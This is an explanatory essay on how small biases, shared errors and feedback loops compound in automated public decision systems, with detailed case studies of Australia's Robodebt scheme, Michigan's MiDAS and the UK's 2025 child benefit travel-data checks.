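# How Small Biases and Errors Compound When AI Systems Make Institutional Decisions

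## How a small error becomes a large harm

Public agencies, hospitals, police forces, banks and employers use automated decision systems, which are software that makes decisions about people or produces a score that largely settles the decision. Some of these systems follow fixed rules that officials wrote, and others are statistical models fitted to past cases. They are common. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 60% of the population of the United States lives in places where judges consult a risk score before deciding whether to release a defendant. It also lists uses in sepsis warnings, predicting school dropout, job programmes, lending and detecting benefit fraud.

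An AI system used for institutional decisions can be right about nearly everyone and still do great damage, because the institution acts on its output many thousands of times, passes the results from one office to the next, and often feeds them back into the system as data. The harm therefore depends at least as much on what the institution does with an error as on the error's initial size.

### Terms

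A housing benefit office might use software to score every claim for fraud. *Bias* is error that leans the same way each time, as when the software scores people with irregular wages too high every month. *Noise* is error that varies at random from one judgment to the next, as when a caseworker reads the same file on Monday and on Friday and reaches two different verdicts. Averaging many judgments reduces noise but not bias. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors also count a single judge's lasting quirks as noise, but *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026), a mathematical model of panels and screening stages, uses the word only for what changes between one judgment and the next. The narrower sense is more useful here because a lasting quirk adds up over repeated decisions, while a random slip mostly does not.

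A *threshold* is the score at which the institution acts. If the threshold is 80 points, the office investigates a claim that scores 80 and leaves one at 79 alone. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters. The office wants to find fraud, but its software was trained on repayment orders, which can follow honest mistakes. A *false positive* is a case the system wrongly flags, such as an honest claimant marked as suspect.

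In an *error cascade*, one stage's error becomes the next stage's input and causes further errors or harms. For example, a wrong income figure produces an overpayment on paper, the overpayment becomes a debt, and the debt goes on the claimant's credit file. In a *feedback loop*, a system's decisions shape the data used for its later decisions. If investigators visit mostly people with irregular wages and find some fraud among them, next year's software has more evidence that irregular wages predict fraud. A *silent failure* goes unnoticed because the output looks normal and isn't routinely checked against the truth. For example, the office's letters go out on time, but nobody counts how many were wrong.

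### Where the idea comes from

The idea that small faults can bring down a large system owes much to the sociologist Charles Perrow, who began with a paper on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and published *Normal Accidents* in 1984. He singled out two properties of risky systems, interactive complexity and tight coupling. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) defines a system as interactively complex when its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or quickly understand. A system is tightly coupled when each part depends so closely on many others that a change in one rapidly alters the rest. When a system has both properties, a small local failure, of the sort every complex system has, can spread before anyone understands it.

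Perrow reserved the term "normal accident" for cases in which everyone tries hard to play safe but failures combine anyway. Many famous disasters don't fit that definition. Perrow (2012), *Getting to Catastrophe*, classes Chernobyl and Fukushima as failures of management, and notes that Fukushima's operator eventually admitted to ignoring warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis. His remedy for true normal accidents was modularity, building a system from separate units so that a failure in one doesn't spread to the others. He thought society should give up systems that couldn't be made modular and whose failure could be catastrophic.

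Dulac and colleagues accept the two properties but find the conclusion too pessimistic. They argue that Perrow considered only one safety measure, redundancy, which does add complexity. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, for example, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant. But designers can also simplify a system or loosen the links between its parts. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors, limits the handovers between them and keeps aircraft far apart, so that a controller has time to correct a mistake.

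Perrow's theory of normal accidents only partly fits an office that pays benefits. AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents*, an entry on a US government site about patient safety, counts many health care organisations as complex but only hospitals as tightly coupled, since a process there must finish within a certain time once it has begun. A benefits letter can wait a week, so the coupling in such an office comes instead from software that passes each result to the next stage with nobody in between who can stop it. A *Book Review* of *Normal Accidents* observes that Perrow also leaves out harms that are diffuse and happen by design, such as the effects of burning fossil fuel. Wrong decisions about benefits, loans or jobs often do similarly diffuse harm.

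In the safety paper *Unsafe at any AUC* (AUC is a common measure of a model's accuracy), Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) stress that harm can occur while every component works as specified. One of their examples is a US health model that used the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for illness and so underestimated the needs of Black patients. Its developers had worried about bias but did not see that the proxy was biased.

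The closest earlier concept in AI is the "data cascade". *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021) defines it as "compounding events causing negative, downstream effects from data issues". The Google Research team interviewed 53 people who built AI for health, farming, road safety and similar fields in India, the United States and several African countries. Of those interviewed, 92% had experienced at least one cascade, and 45.3% had experienced two or more in a single project. Eye disease models trained on clean images failed on images with small specks of dust. Wind and rain moved traffic cameras slightly, and the software that detected violations stopped working. Cascades that began with such physical changes took up to two or three years to become apparent. In an Indian wildlife project, rangers disputed a model's forecasts of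 where poachers would strike, and the developers learned that most past attacks were missing from their data. The figures are based on self-reports from people recruited partly through personal contacts, so the 92% is not an estimate for AI projects in general.

Others have since extended the idea to workplace inequality and AI supply chains. Kellogg Insight's *Slowing AI's Domino Effect on Workplace Inequality* (2025), drawing on a review of more than 300 articles, describes an "inequality cascade" in which small choices about how a system is designed, introduced and used add up to unequal pay and prospects. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examines chains of companies in which one firm's AI output becomes another firm's input or training data. These chains lack the modularity that Perrow recommended, and a firm at the end of one can rarely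 trace a fault to its source.

### Scale

Suppose an agency checks one million people, of whom 0.5% are cheating. Its test catches 90% of the cheats and wrongly flags 1% of the honest people.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating | 4,500 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Honest | 9,950 | 985,050 | 995,000 |
| Total | 14,450 | 985,550 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 14,450 flags, 9,950 (69%) fall on honest people. Yet the test classifies 98.96% of the million people correctly, so the agency could truthfully call it 99% accurate. Both figures are possible because honest people outnumber cheats by 199 to 1, so a small error rate among honest people produces more flags than a high detection rate among cheats.

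The result depends heavily on how common cheating is. If 10% of the people were cheating, the same test would flag 90,000 cheats and 9,000 honest people, and only 9% of its flags would be wrong. An agency that tries out a test on a batch of suspicious files and then runs it on everybody should expect a much larger share of its flags to be wrong, even if the test hasn't changed. A higher threshold would reduce that share but miss more cheats. To bring the wrong flags down to half of the total while still catching 4,500 cheats, the agency would have to cut the share of honest people it flags from 1% to about 0.45%.

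The harm to the 9,950 people depends on what the flag triggers. If it prompts a caseworker to review the file, most of them may never know they were flagged, but if it stops a payment, all of them lose income.

Using one system for every case also removes a protection that large offices have by accident. Officials have different quirks, so a claimant who would fare badly with one may fare well with another, whereas software applies the same quirks to every file. Arbuzov makes the same point about people. If one interviewer meets every applicant to a firm, that person's biases influence every hire.

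### Stages

Many decisions involve several successive stages, as when an employer uses a form, a test, a video interview and two meetings. Suppose that two groups are equally able, that their scores follow a bell curve, and that a scoring system marks the second group an eighth of a standard deviation too low. Few people would notice this bias. At a stage where 50% of the first group pass, 45% of the second group pass, which is 90% of the first group's rate.

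If 50% of the first group and 45% of the second pass each of five gates, 31 of every 1,000 people in the first group reach the end, compared with 18 of every 1,000 in the second. The second group's success rate is then 59% of the first's (0.9⁵ = 0.59). The same bias has a larger effect when the gates are stricter. If only 10% of the first group pass a gate, about 8% of the second do, a ratio of 80%. After five gates at that ratio, the second group's success rate would be about a third of the first's.

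The calculation assumes that the ratio stays the same at every gate. In real selection it may change, because each gate alters the pool of candidates that reaches the next. The disparity also compounds only if the errors consistently favor one group. Random errors that affect both groups equally at each gate exclude good candidates from both, but leave the ratio between the groups close to one.

### Shared error

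An obvious remedy for a fallible judge is to add more judges and average their scores. How much this helps depends on how far they err together. Let each of k judges make an error with variance s² (a measure of how widely the errors spread), and let r be the correlation between any two judges' errors, so that r is 0 when they err independently and 1 when they err as one. The variance of the sum of their errors is ks² + k(k−1)rs². Dividing by k² gives the variance of the average:

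s²[r + (1−r)/k]

When r is 0, the bracket is 1/k, and a large panel removes almost all the error. When r is above 0, the bracket never falls below r, however large the panel. The panel reduces bias as well as k/[1 + (k−1)r] independent judges would. For twelve judges whose biases correlate at 0.9, that is 12/10.9, or about 1.1 independent judges. If their noise is independent, however, averaging shrinks it to 0.29 of one judge's. Arbuzov remarks that such a panel becomes more confident while staying almost as biased as a single member. The formula doesn't include any bias that every possible judge shares, and averaging doesn't reduce it.

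The 0.9 is an illustration, and Arbuzov concedes that nobody has yet estimated the model's bias terms from a real panel. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured shared errors in language models, which are AI models trained on text that companies now also use to grade other models' output. Nine models from seven developers read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The answer chosen by most of 100 human readers counted as correct. The models' errors correlated at 0.39 on average, so the nine were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. A majority vote got 72.0% right, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% expected from nine independent judges of the same quality. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine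 agreed, they were wrong about one time in eleven.

Many of the test items divide human readers too, but Kohli found that their difficulty explained only a small part of the shortfall. More sophisticated ways of combining the models' votes recovered at most 11% of the shortfall. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may share more or fewer errors.

In *SynthAVE* (2026), which measured labels for online shopping, 21 combinations of model and instructions were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, nearly the same figure as in the previous measurement. This time, however, the panel outperformed each of its members. Errors correlated at 0.53 between judges from the same model family and at 0.34 between judges from different families. An institution that wants a second opinion therefore gains more from a different model than from the same model with new instructions, though neither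 is close to independent.

### Feedback

Feedback enlarges an error over time. A system's decision determines what the institution sees next, and the institution treats that as new evidence. Police who patrol one district more heavily record more crime there, and a model trained on those records directs patrols back to it. Mathematicians describe this process with an urn in which each ball drawn is returned along with another of the same colour, which makes that colour more likely to be drawn again.

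Retraining can fail to reveal a model's errors when the model's own decisions determine which outcomes are recorded. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a simple example in which the decision-maker accepts only one type of applicant and every accepted applicant turns out well. Retraining on those results provides no information about the other applicants, so the model looks flawless on its own data regardless of what the rejected applicants would have done.

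Feedback does not always make a small bias grow. Arbuzov models a team that hires its own replacements and whose members somewhat prefer applicants of their own type. When the preference is weak, a chance majority tends to fade, because the larger group also supplies most of the people who leave. Above a certain threshold of preference, the majority tends to grow instead and can last for a very long time. A larger applicant pool lowers that threshold, because smaller differences in score then decide between the top applicants. A small bias that is harmless in one institution may therefore sustain itself in another.

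### Why nobody notices

Institutions often fail to correct errors because they never see the outcomes that would reveal them. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) gives two examples. If a judge denies bail, nobody learns whether the defendant would have returned to court, and if a bank refuses a loan, nobody learns whether the applicant would have repaid. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) warns that standard statistical corrections often cannot deal with it. Because a bank sees its borrowers' defaults but not the repayments that rejected applicants would have made, experience corrects its bad loans but not its mistaken refusals.

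Audits can also miss errors in decisions about rejected people. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that a fairness check on accepted people alone misses any disparity among the rejected. An auditor can fill the gap with predicted outcomes, but errors in the predictions then distort the check. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* develops another approach, which uses disagreement between officials, since a person refused by one might have been accepted by another. That evidence is lost when a single system replaces the officials.

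Two judges who agree on a case may both be wrong. Comparing their decisions reveals only where they differ, so it can't detect an error they share. Arbuzov concludes that shared errors show up only on cases with known answers, which an institution with selective labels lacks.

The people wrongly flagged live in different towns and each sees only their own letter, so none can tell whether the mistake is isolated or part of a pattern. Most of them may not appeal. Suppose that one in twenty of the 9,950 honest people in the earlier example does. The agency then receives about 500 appeals against 14,450 flags, or 3.4%. A manager could easily mistake that for the error rate, which is actually 69%.

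Managers also tend to watch other numbers. Liu and colleagues find that institutions judge most of these systems on how accurately they predict, and that nobody is responsible for whether people end up better off. Kroll and colleagues describe organisations that see safety work as a source of cost and delay, and cultures in which nobody wants bad news. Savings and speed are misleading measures here. An agency that counts money recovered will record a mistaken debt as a success once the person pays it.

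*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) examined 36 publicly documented AI incidents and found that 19 of them (53%) were silent, meaning that no alert fired and the failure came to light through an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint. Infrastructure faults typically surfaced within two hours, while the five faults in how a system was evaluated were all silent and typically took 30 days to surface. The sample is small and probably understates the problem. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of silent failures in one running AI system, notes that any such list includes only failures that were eventually discovered.

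### Fixed rules and learned models

Several of the best-documented failures involved no machine learning. The software compared two databases or applied a rule short enough to write on a card. Liu and colleagues say their analysis applies to any predictive system, from a simple regression to a language model. A rule that matches tax records against benefit claims is not strictly a prediction, so it falls outside their definition, but the mechanisms above still apply. The false-positive calculation requires only an error rate and a number of people, and the calculation for stages requires only a ratio and a number of gates, so neither depends on how the software reached its answer.

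Anyone with access to a fixed rule can read it and may find a flaw within hours, whereas finding a flaw in a learned model usually takes testing. A fixed rule also does not retrain itself, so it responds to feedback only when people revise it. Failures of rule-based systems are therefore especially informative about institutions, because the opacity of machine learning cannot explain why an error in a readable rule survives for years.

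## Robodebt: one wrong assumption applied to hundreds of thousands of people

Robodebt is the popular name for an automated scheme that the Australian government used from 2015 to 2019 to try to recover benefits it believed it had overpaid. The software compared two sets of records and did a division, with no machine learning involved. Based on the result, the government demanded about A$1.76 billion from roughly 433,000 people. The fullest account comes from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, whose overview appears in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

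### From a tax record to a debt

Benefits for unemployed people and students in Australia depend on what the recipient earns in each fortnight. Recipients declared those earnings to Centrelink, the benefits service of the Department of Human Services. Employers separately told the tax office how much they had paid each worker, but they did not have to date the work more precisely than the financial year. The scheme joined the two records in four steps:

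1. The department compared the employer's figure with the income that the person had declared. If the two differed, it asked the person to go online and explain.
2. If the person did not reply, could not explain the difference or agreed with the employer's figure, the software spread that figure evenly over the period the employer had given. This was often the whole year, or 26 fortnights.
3. Wherever the averaged income was high enough to have reduced the benefit, the software assumed an overpayment. The sum became a debt, to which the department could add a 10% penalty.
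4. The department took the money out of current benefits or tax refunds, or passed the debt to collectors.

In a simplified example, a person earns A$26,000 in 13 fortnights of work, loses the job and spends the other 13 fortnights of the year on benefit with no other income. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$150 a fortnight.

| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights at work, no benefit | 13 fortnights on benefit, no work |
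|---|---|---|
| Actual income | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged income | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Correct cut in benefit | none to cut | A$0 |
| Cut after averaging | none to cut | A$425 |

The person declared everything correctly and owes nothing. But the average is A$850 above the limit, so the department claims back A$425 for each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,525. With the penalty, the demand is A$6,077.50.

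Averaging leaves the annual total unchanged, so its errors over the 26 fortnights add up to zero. But the department adjusts payments only for fortnights when the person was on benefit. The average is A$1,000 too low in each fortnight at work, but the person was not claiming then, so there is no benefit to adjust upwards. The only errors that affect the result are those that overstate income while the person was on benefit, so a method that is unbiased over the whole year becomes biased against the person.

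This is why income earned while off benefit is the main source of false debts. Suppose instead that the person is on benefit all year and earns A$600 in each of 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13. The benefit should be cut by A$225 in each working fortnight, or A$2,925 over the year. Averaging gives an income of A$300 and a cut of A$75 in every fortnight, or A$1,950 over the year. An office that added up all 26 fortnights would conclude that it owed the person A$975. An office that counted only the fortnights in which the average exceeded the declared income would claim a debt of A$975, which is still less than a fifth of the false debt in the first example.

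Deanna Amato, whose lawsuit helped end the scheme, had a working year almost identical to the one in the first example. She worked full time for the first half of the financial year, which begins in July in Australia, then stopped to study and claimed a student benefit. The department spread her wages over the whole year and demanded A$2,754 from her, according to Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019).

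### How far incomes strayed from the average

Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher at the Australian National University, tested the assumption in his *Report to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), which he summarised in The Conversation. He used government data on people who received the main working-age benefits from 2010–11 to 2018–19. Among recipients with any income, fewer than 3% of those on youth payments had a stable income over the financial year. The share was around 5% for people on Newstart, the main unemployment benefit, or the student payment Austudy, and between 5% and 10% for people on parenting payments.

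Among recipients with variable incomes, more than 90% had periods when their fortnightly income was more than A$100 above or below their average, and more than 80% had periods when the gap exceeded A$200. Where a benefit falls by 50 cents for each extra dollar of income, a A$200 error changes it by A$100 a fortnight. People also often moved on and off benefits. About 783,000 people were receiving Newstart at the start of 2015–16, and during the year about 500,000 joined and 325,000 left.

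By 2015, official statistics had shown for seven years that around half of casual workers had pay that varied from one pay period to the next. Governments had also amended benefits law more than 20 times since 1980 to encourage recipients to take part-time and casual jobs. The department's software nevertheless treated earnings as steady, even though public policy encouraged work in which pay often varied.

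Whiteford's figures show that the assumption was false for nearly everyone with earnings, but they do not measure how many of the debts were wrong. Some recipients had declared too little income and did owe money. Averaging could still get the amount wrong, and these recipients had no way to tell because the debt notices did not explain the calculation.

### What automation changed

The department had matched its records against tax data for years before Robodebt. It treated a discrepancy as a reason to look at a file, and its officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the most likely overpayments. An officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not resolve the discrepancy, required the employer to supply detailed pay records. Officers sometimes averaged income, but only in limited circumstances and often after the recipient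 had agreed that the result matched their real earnings.

From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 letters a week, starting as many cases each week as its officers had once reviewed in a year. The software applied averaging by default.

The extra cases were also less likely to involve overpayments. Officials had found 866,857 discrepancies for the first three financial years and assumed that they represented a great deal of recoverable money. Holmes points out that a discrepancy need not mean an overpayment, and that the files already reviewed had probably yielded most of the money. The department therefore took a method that had worked on its most suspicious files, removed the human check, and applied it to the rest. Even with a sound test, a larger share of the flags would have been wrong in this group.

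The officers had been the only safeguard against demanding payment on the basis of a misleading annual figure. They were removed deliberately because the projected savings depended on it. The department also introduced further errors by rushing to launch the online system without properly evaluating its pilot. The software sometimes deleted income that people had declared, or counted the same wages twice when it failed to match an employer's name.

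### Who had to prove what

Robodebt shifted the burden of proof from the department to the recipient, who had to show that no debt existed, sometimes for work done five years earlier. Centrelink's website had advised people to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had closed, others were unhelpful, and some recipients did not want a former boss to learn that they had been on benefits. The department could legally compel employers to hand over pay records, but recipients had no such power.

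Officials also made it hard to reply. They left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters to push people online, and many letters went to addresses that were years out of date. Only about 40% of people made contact in the 2015 pilots, so the department knew before the launch that most recipients might never answer. It still built a system that treated a failure to reply as grounds for a debt.

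People who answered the letter could be charged just as much as those who didn't. The letter asked them to confirm their employer and annual pay, and many did because the figure was correct. Nobody warned them that the software would then average it. By 27 January 2017 the department had raised debts from averaged earnings against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

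The Guardian's *Centrelink debt scandal* (2017) reported that the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, Richard Glenn, thought the system had moved complicated fact-finding from the department onto individuals. This also made it easier for the department to miss its own errors. An officer who rang an employer might discover that averaging had given the wrong answer, but the department would not find out if a recipient gave up and paid.

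### Why it lasted

Robodebt's errors soon became public. By December 2016, newspapers and social media were full of reports of people with demonstrably wrong debts, including some who first heard of theirs from a debt collector. That month the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, wrote to the minister and identified averaging as a cause. Holmes judged that the scheme's cruelty and probable illegality were apparent by early 2017, and that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised it then.

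Instead it grew. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) gives 220,439 reviews for the phase before 2017 and 928,751 for the two phases that followed, which means that about four-fifths of the reviews came after the problem was public. (Britain corrected a comparable error in its child benefit checks of 2025 far sooner.)

The legal flaw was documented from the start. In late 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that the law based benefits on actual fortnightly income and that averaging might not comply. In February 2015 officials told ministers that the plan would need new legislation. By 3 March they had drafted a Cabinet proposal stating that no new legislation was needed, and had left averaging out of the plan's description. An honest amendment would have retroactively reduced benefits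 that people had been entitled to receive, and Holmes thinks Parliament and the public would have resisted it.

After the outcry, another in-house lawyer advised that the department could use averaging "as a last resort", but cited no statute or case. Social Services passed this advice to the Ombudsman. When he pressed for earlier advice, officials handed over the 2014 opinion and falsely claimed that the process had changed since. His report, *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), criticised the way the department ran the scheme but accepted that it raised accurate debts on the information available. Ministers then used the report to answer critics. In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz wrote in a draft opinion that averaging was not permissible. Officials did not act on the draft or have it finalised, and that October the department began a new phase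 of the scheme that included 247,459 reviews.

People could challenge a debt at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and several of its members had already reached the same conclusion, setting debts aside because averaging alone could not prove what anyone had earned. The department obeyed each order but did not change the rule. It also did not appeal, which would have produced a ruling from a higher tier. The tribunal did not publish these first-tier decisions, so recipients could not learn that others had won on the same argument.

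The expected savings also kept the scheme going. The 2015 budget counted on saving A$1.7 billion over five years from a package of welfare measures, mostly from Robodebt. A minister who stopped the averaging would have had to find that money elsewhere. But officials had overestimated both the number of debts and their average size, and they had to hire large numbers of temporary staff when the online system failed. Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* puts the cost to government agencies at A$971 million.

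Most people who received a demand eventually paid at least part of it. Holmes has no doubt that some paid money they did not owe because they lacked the documents or the strength to dispute the debt. Those payments were counted as money recovered.

### How the courts ended it

Two lawsuits in 2019 had more effect than the tribunal rulings. In the first, brought by a woman named Masterton, government lawyers advised the department in March that the debt had no statutory basis. The department recalculated her debt as zero, hoping this would end the case. It had dealt with tribunal cases the same way.

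Amato, who brought the second case, learned of her debt in January 2019, when the government intercepted her entire tax refund of A$1,709.87 because the letters had gone to an old address, according to Carney (2019), a law professor and early critic of the scheme. The department later found other evidence of her income and cut the debt from A$2,754 to A$1.48, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, but she continued the case. In September the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence that the person had earned a steady income over exactly the period in question. On 19 November the government announced that it would no longer raise debts on averaging alone. It conceded the case, and the Federal Court declared the debt invalid that month.

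In 2020 the government promised to refund what it had collected through averaging and to cancel the rest. Recipients had also brought a class action, which settled for a further A$112 million. In the judgment approving the settlement, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, Murphy (2021) called the affair a "shameful chapter" in the running of the benefits system. The law firm Gordon Legal ran the case on a no-win, no-fee basis and promised to pay any costs the court awarded against the claimants if they lost. Although the scheme had reached hundreds of thousands of people, Murphy doubted that the case could have gone ahead unless the firm took on those risks.

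### Counting the people and the money

Published counts of the victims range from 125,000 to more than 600,000, mainly because they cover different groups. The Federal Court of Australia's summary of the 2021 judgment divides the class action's members into categories that explain most of the differences.

| Group | People (approximate) |
|---|---|
| Had a debt from averaging and paid some or all of it | 381,000 |
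| Had a debt from averaging and paid nothing | 52,000 |
| Paid more than they really owed, outside the groups above | 13,000 |
| Had a debt that the department had worked out from payslips, bank statements and the like | 202,000 |
| All members of the class action | 648,000 |

The usual figure of 433,000 is the sum of the first two rows. In a July 2023 statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Albanese spoke of more than 500,000 victims, a round number that matches none of these groups. The 125,000 are the people who registered for the later settlement. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) set a deadline of 6 March 2026 for that settlement.

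The sources give nearly the same figures for the money involved. Murphy puts the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, about A$4,070 per person affected, and the amount recovered at A$751 million, about A$1,970 per person affected. Holmes gives A$1.751 billion and A$746 million, and the Senate inquiry report *Accountability and justice* gives A$1.73 billion and almost A$752 million.

These totals do not include the worst of the harm. Members of the class action told the court of financial hardship, serious anxiety, thoughts of suicide and shame at being wrongly branded welfare cheats. One mother said her son had killed himself after the government demanded payment of a debt that, she said, he did not owe.

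### Blame and redress

Murphy saw little evidence in 2021 that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and he preferred to explain it as a blunder. The Royal Commission, which could compel documents and question witnesses, found dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. It referred six people to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission, whose *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) concluded in March that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials who were preparing the Cabinet proposal in 2015, and Serena Wilson of Social Services had done the same to the Ombudsman in 2017. The investigators cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison, who was minister for social services in 2015 and later prime minister. They referred nobody for prosecution,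 because key admissions would not be admissible in a criminal trial.

Robodebt is therefore only partly an example of a small error that compounds. The wrong assumption and the automation explain how so many false debts arose so quickly, but not why the debts continued after 2016, when the people in charge had the information they needed to stop them.

The commission's evidence also reopened the question of compensation. Gordon Legal appealed against the 2021 settlement in 2024. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* records that the Federal Court approved a new settlement of A$548.5 million on 23 June 2026. Of this, A$475 million goes to the 125,000 registered claimants, an average of A$3,800 each. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost of the affair to the government at more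 than A$2.4 billion, well above the savings it had hoped for. In September Parliament passed the *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (OPAX, 2026) to protect the payments from tax and income tests. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reported that claimants should receive them before the end of 2026. Caulfield's *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (2026) reports that the company that funded the lawsuit has appealed over its share.

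The government accepted all 56 of the commission's numbered recommendations, at least in principle. The commission recommended that agencies using automation publish the rules their software applies, explain them in plain language and give people a clear route to review. This would have helped recipients understand their debts, but critics had worked out the averaging rule by the end of 2016 and the scheme continued. Two other recommendations address the failure more directly. Publishing first-tier tribunal decisions would make it harder for officials to keep adverse rulings private, and attaching legal advice to Cabinet proposals would make it harder for them to omit warnings.

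### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan had already made a similar mistake, with the more serious accusation of fraud. In October 2013 its Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, which used fixed rules to compare claimants' statements with employers' records. When the two conflicted, the system sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account they no longer used. If the claimant didn't answer within ten days, MiDAS could issue a finding of fraud without any employee reviewing the case. It also spread earnings evenly over the weeks of a calendar quarter, so a person who had worked for part of a quarter and then honestly claimed benefits could appear to have hidden wages. The penalty was up to four times the disputed benefits, plus interest, and the state could seize wages and tax refunds to collect it.

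The agency stopped making fully automatic findings in 2015, after claimants had sued. It first reviewed about 22,000 of these findings and reversed 93%. In a wider review in 2017, 85% of the 40,195 findings that the software had made alone were wrong. Even when staff had played some part, 44% of 22,589 findings were wrong. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so staff involvement may not explain the whole gap. A reversal meant that the agency had not established fraud, and some of these claimants may still have been overpaid.

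By 2017 Michigan had refunded about US$21 million. People who had lost their homes, had their credit damaged or gone bankrupt also wanted damages, but the state argued for years that they had no right to sue. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled in their favour in 2022, and the state agreed to a US$20 million settlement a few months later.

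## The UK child benefit checks of 2025: a safeguard dropped between pilot and rollout

In August 2025 HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), Britain's tax authority, began checking on a large scale for parents who had moved abroad and were still claiming Child Benefit. By the end of October it had stopped payments on 23,794 claims, and about six in ten of those claimants turned out to be entitled to the money. A pilot the year before had produced better results. The fullest account of what changed after the pilot is *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog.

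The system matched two sets of records, and the auditors do not mention any machine learning. HMRC told them that the decisions were not automated and that its staff suspended each payment by hand.

### What the travel records miss

Child Benefit goes to around 6.9 million families, who must normally live in the UK. HMRC may have no contact with a family between a child's birth and sixteenth birthday, so parents who emigrate without telling HMRC can keep receiving the benefit for years. HMRC estimated that it overpaid £270 million of Child Benefit in 2024–25, or 2% of the total, and moving abroad was one of the most common reasons.

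Airlines must send passenger details to the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, before each international flight. HMRC gave the Home Office the names, birth dates and addresses of claimants, and the Home Office told HMRC which of them appeared to have been out of the country for 12 weeks or more.

These records show who intended to travel. Britain does not collect border data on people leaving, so a parent who cancels at the last minute can look the same as one who flew. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* describes a family who missed their flight because their child had a seizure at the departure gate. The search covered only flights, so people who flew out and came back by ferry or Channel Tunnel train seemed never to have returned. So did people who flew out of Northern Ireland, flew back to Dublin and drove home across the land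 border.

The Home Office had warned HMRC that the records could start an enquiry but could not settle where anyone lived.

### The pilot

HMRC ran its pilot from March to December 2024 on a random sample of 200,000 claimants. The Home Office returned 4,262 matches. Experienced staff then looked for each matched claimant in Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the system through which employers deduct income tax, and removed the 527 (12%) who evidently still had jobs in the UK. This check could not help the self-employed, whom PAYE does not cover. Staff removed another 79 cases for other reasons, such as a claimant's death.

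That left 3,656 claimants. HMRC suspended their payments at once and wrote to ask for proof of residence. It found 61% of them ineligible, compared with 50% in its other Child Benefit enquiries, and took this as support for suspending payments first. But 1,411 entitled claimants, 39% of those HMRC wrote to, temporarily lost their benefit while the payroll check was in place.

HMRC drew the pilot sample at random rather than choosing unusually suspicious files, so the pilot would have been a fair guide to the rollout if the procedure had stayed the same.

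### Three changes

Operations staff, analysts and policy staff made two of the changes at a workshop in May 2025. HMRC had planned to use staff who had handled tax credits and knew how to investigate claims, but they were not available in time, so HMRC used temporary staff. Checking payroll records takes judgment, since a person may have gaps between jobs, draw a pension from a former employer or direct a British company from abroad. Participants decided that this was too hard for newcomers and moved the check to the end of the enquiry.

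A check at the end can reach the same answer from the same records, but by then the claimant may have gone weeks without the money. John-Paul Marks, HMRC's chief executive, told MPs in January 2026 that the aim had been to streamline the operation and that staff had wrongly expected no material effect (Treasury Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026).

The workshop also lengthened the letter for anyone who had travelled to the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Some people who move there keep their entitlement under the Brexit withdrawal agreement, and the pilot had shown that HMRC needed more information to identify them. The new letter had 14 pages and 73 questions, 27 of them about the claimant's partner. The pilot's form had 14 questions. HMRC believes that most claimants in the rollout received the long version, which it had not tested or shown to its customer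 service specialists.

The third change was unplanned. The Home Office searched the previous five years of travel instead of the previous 12 months, and HMRC discovered this only after the rollout had begun. The share of claimants who matched was about the same as in the pilot, so the output looked normal. With the longer period, the search could flag a parent for an absence that had ended before the child was born. The payroll check might have caught some of these cases if it had still come first.

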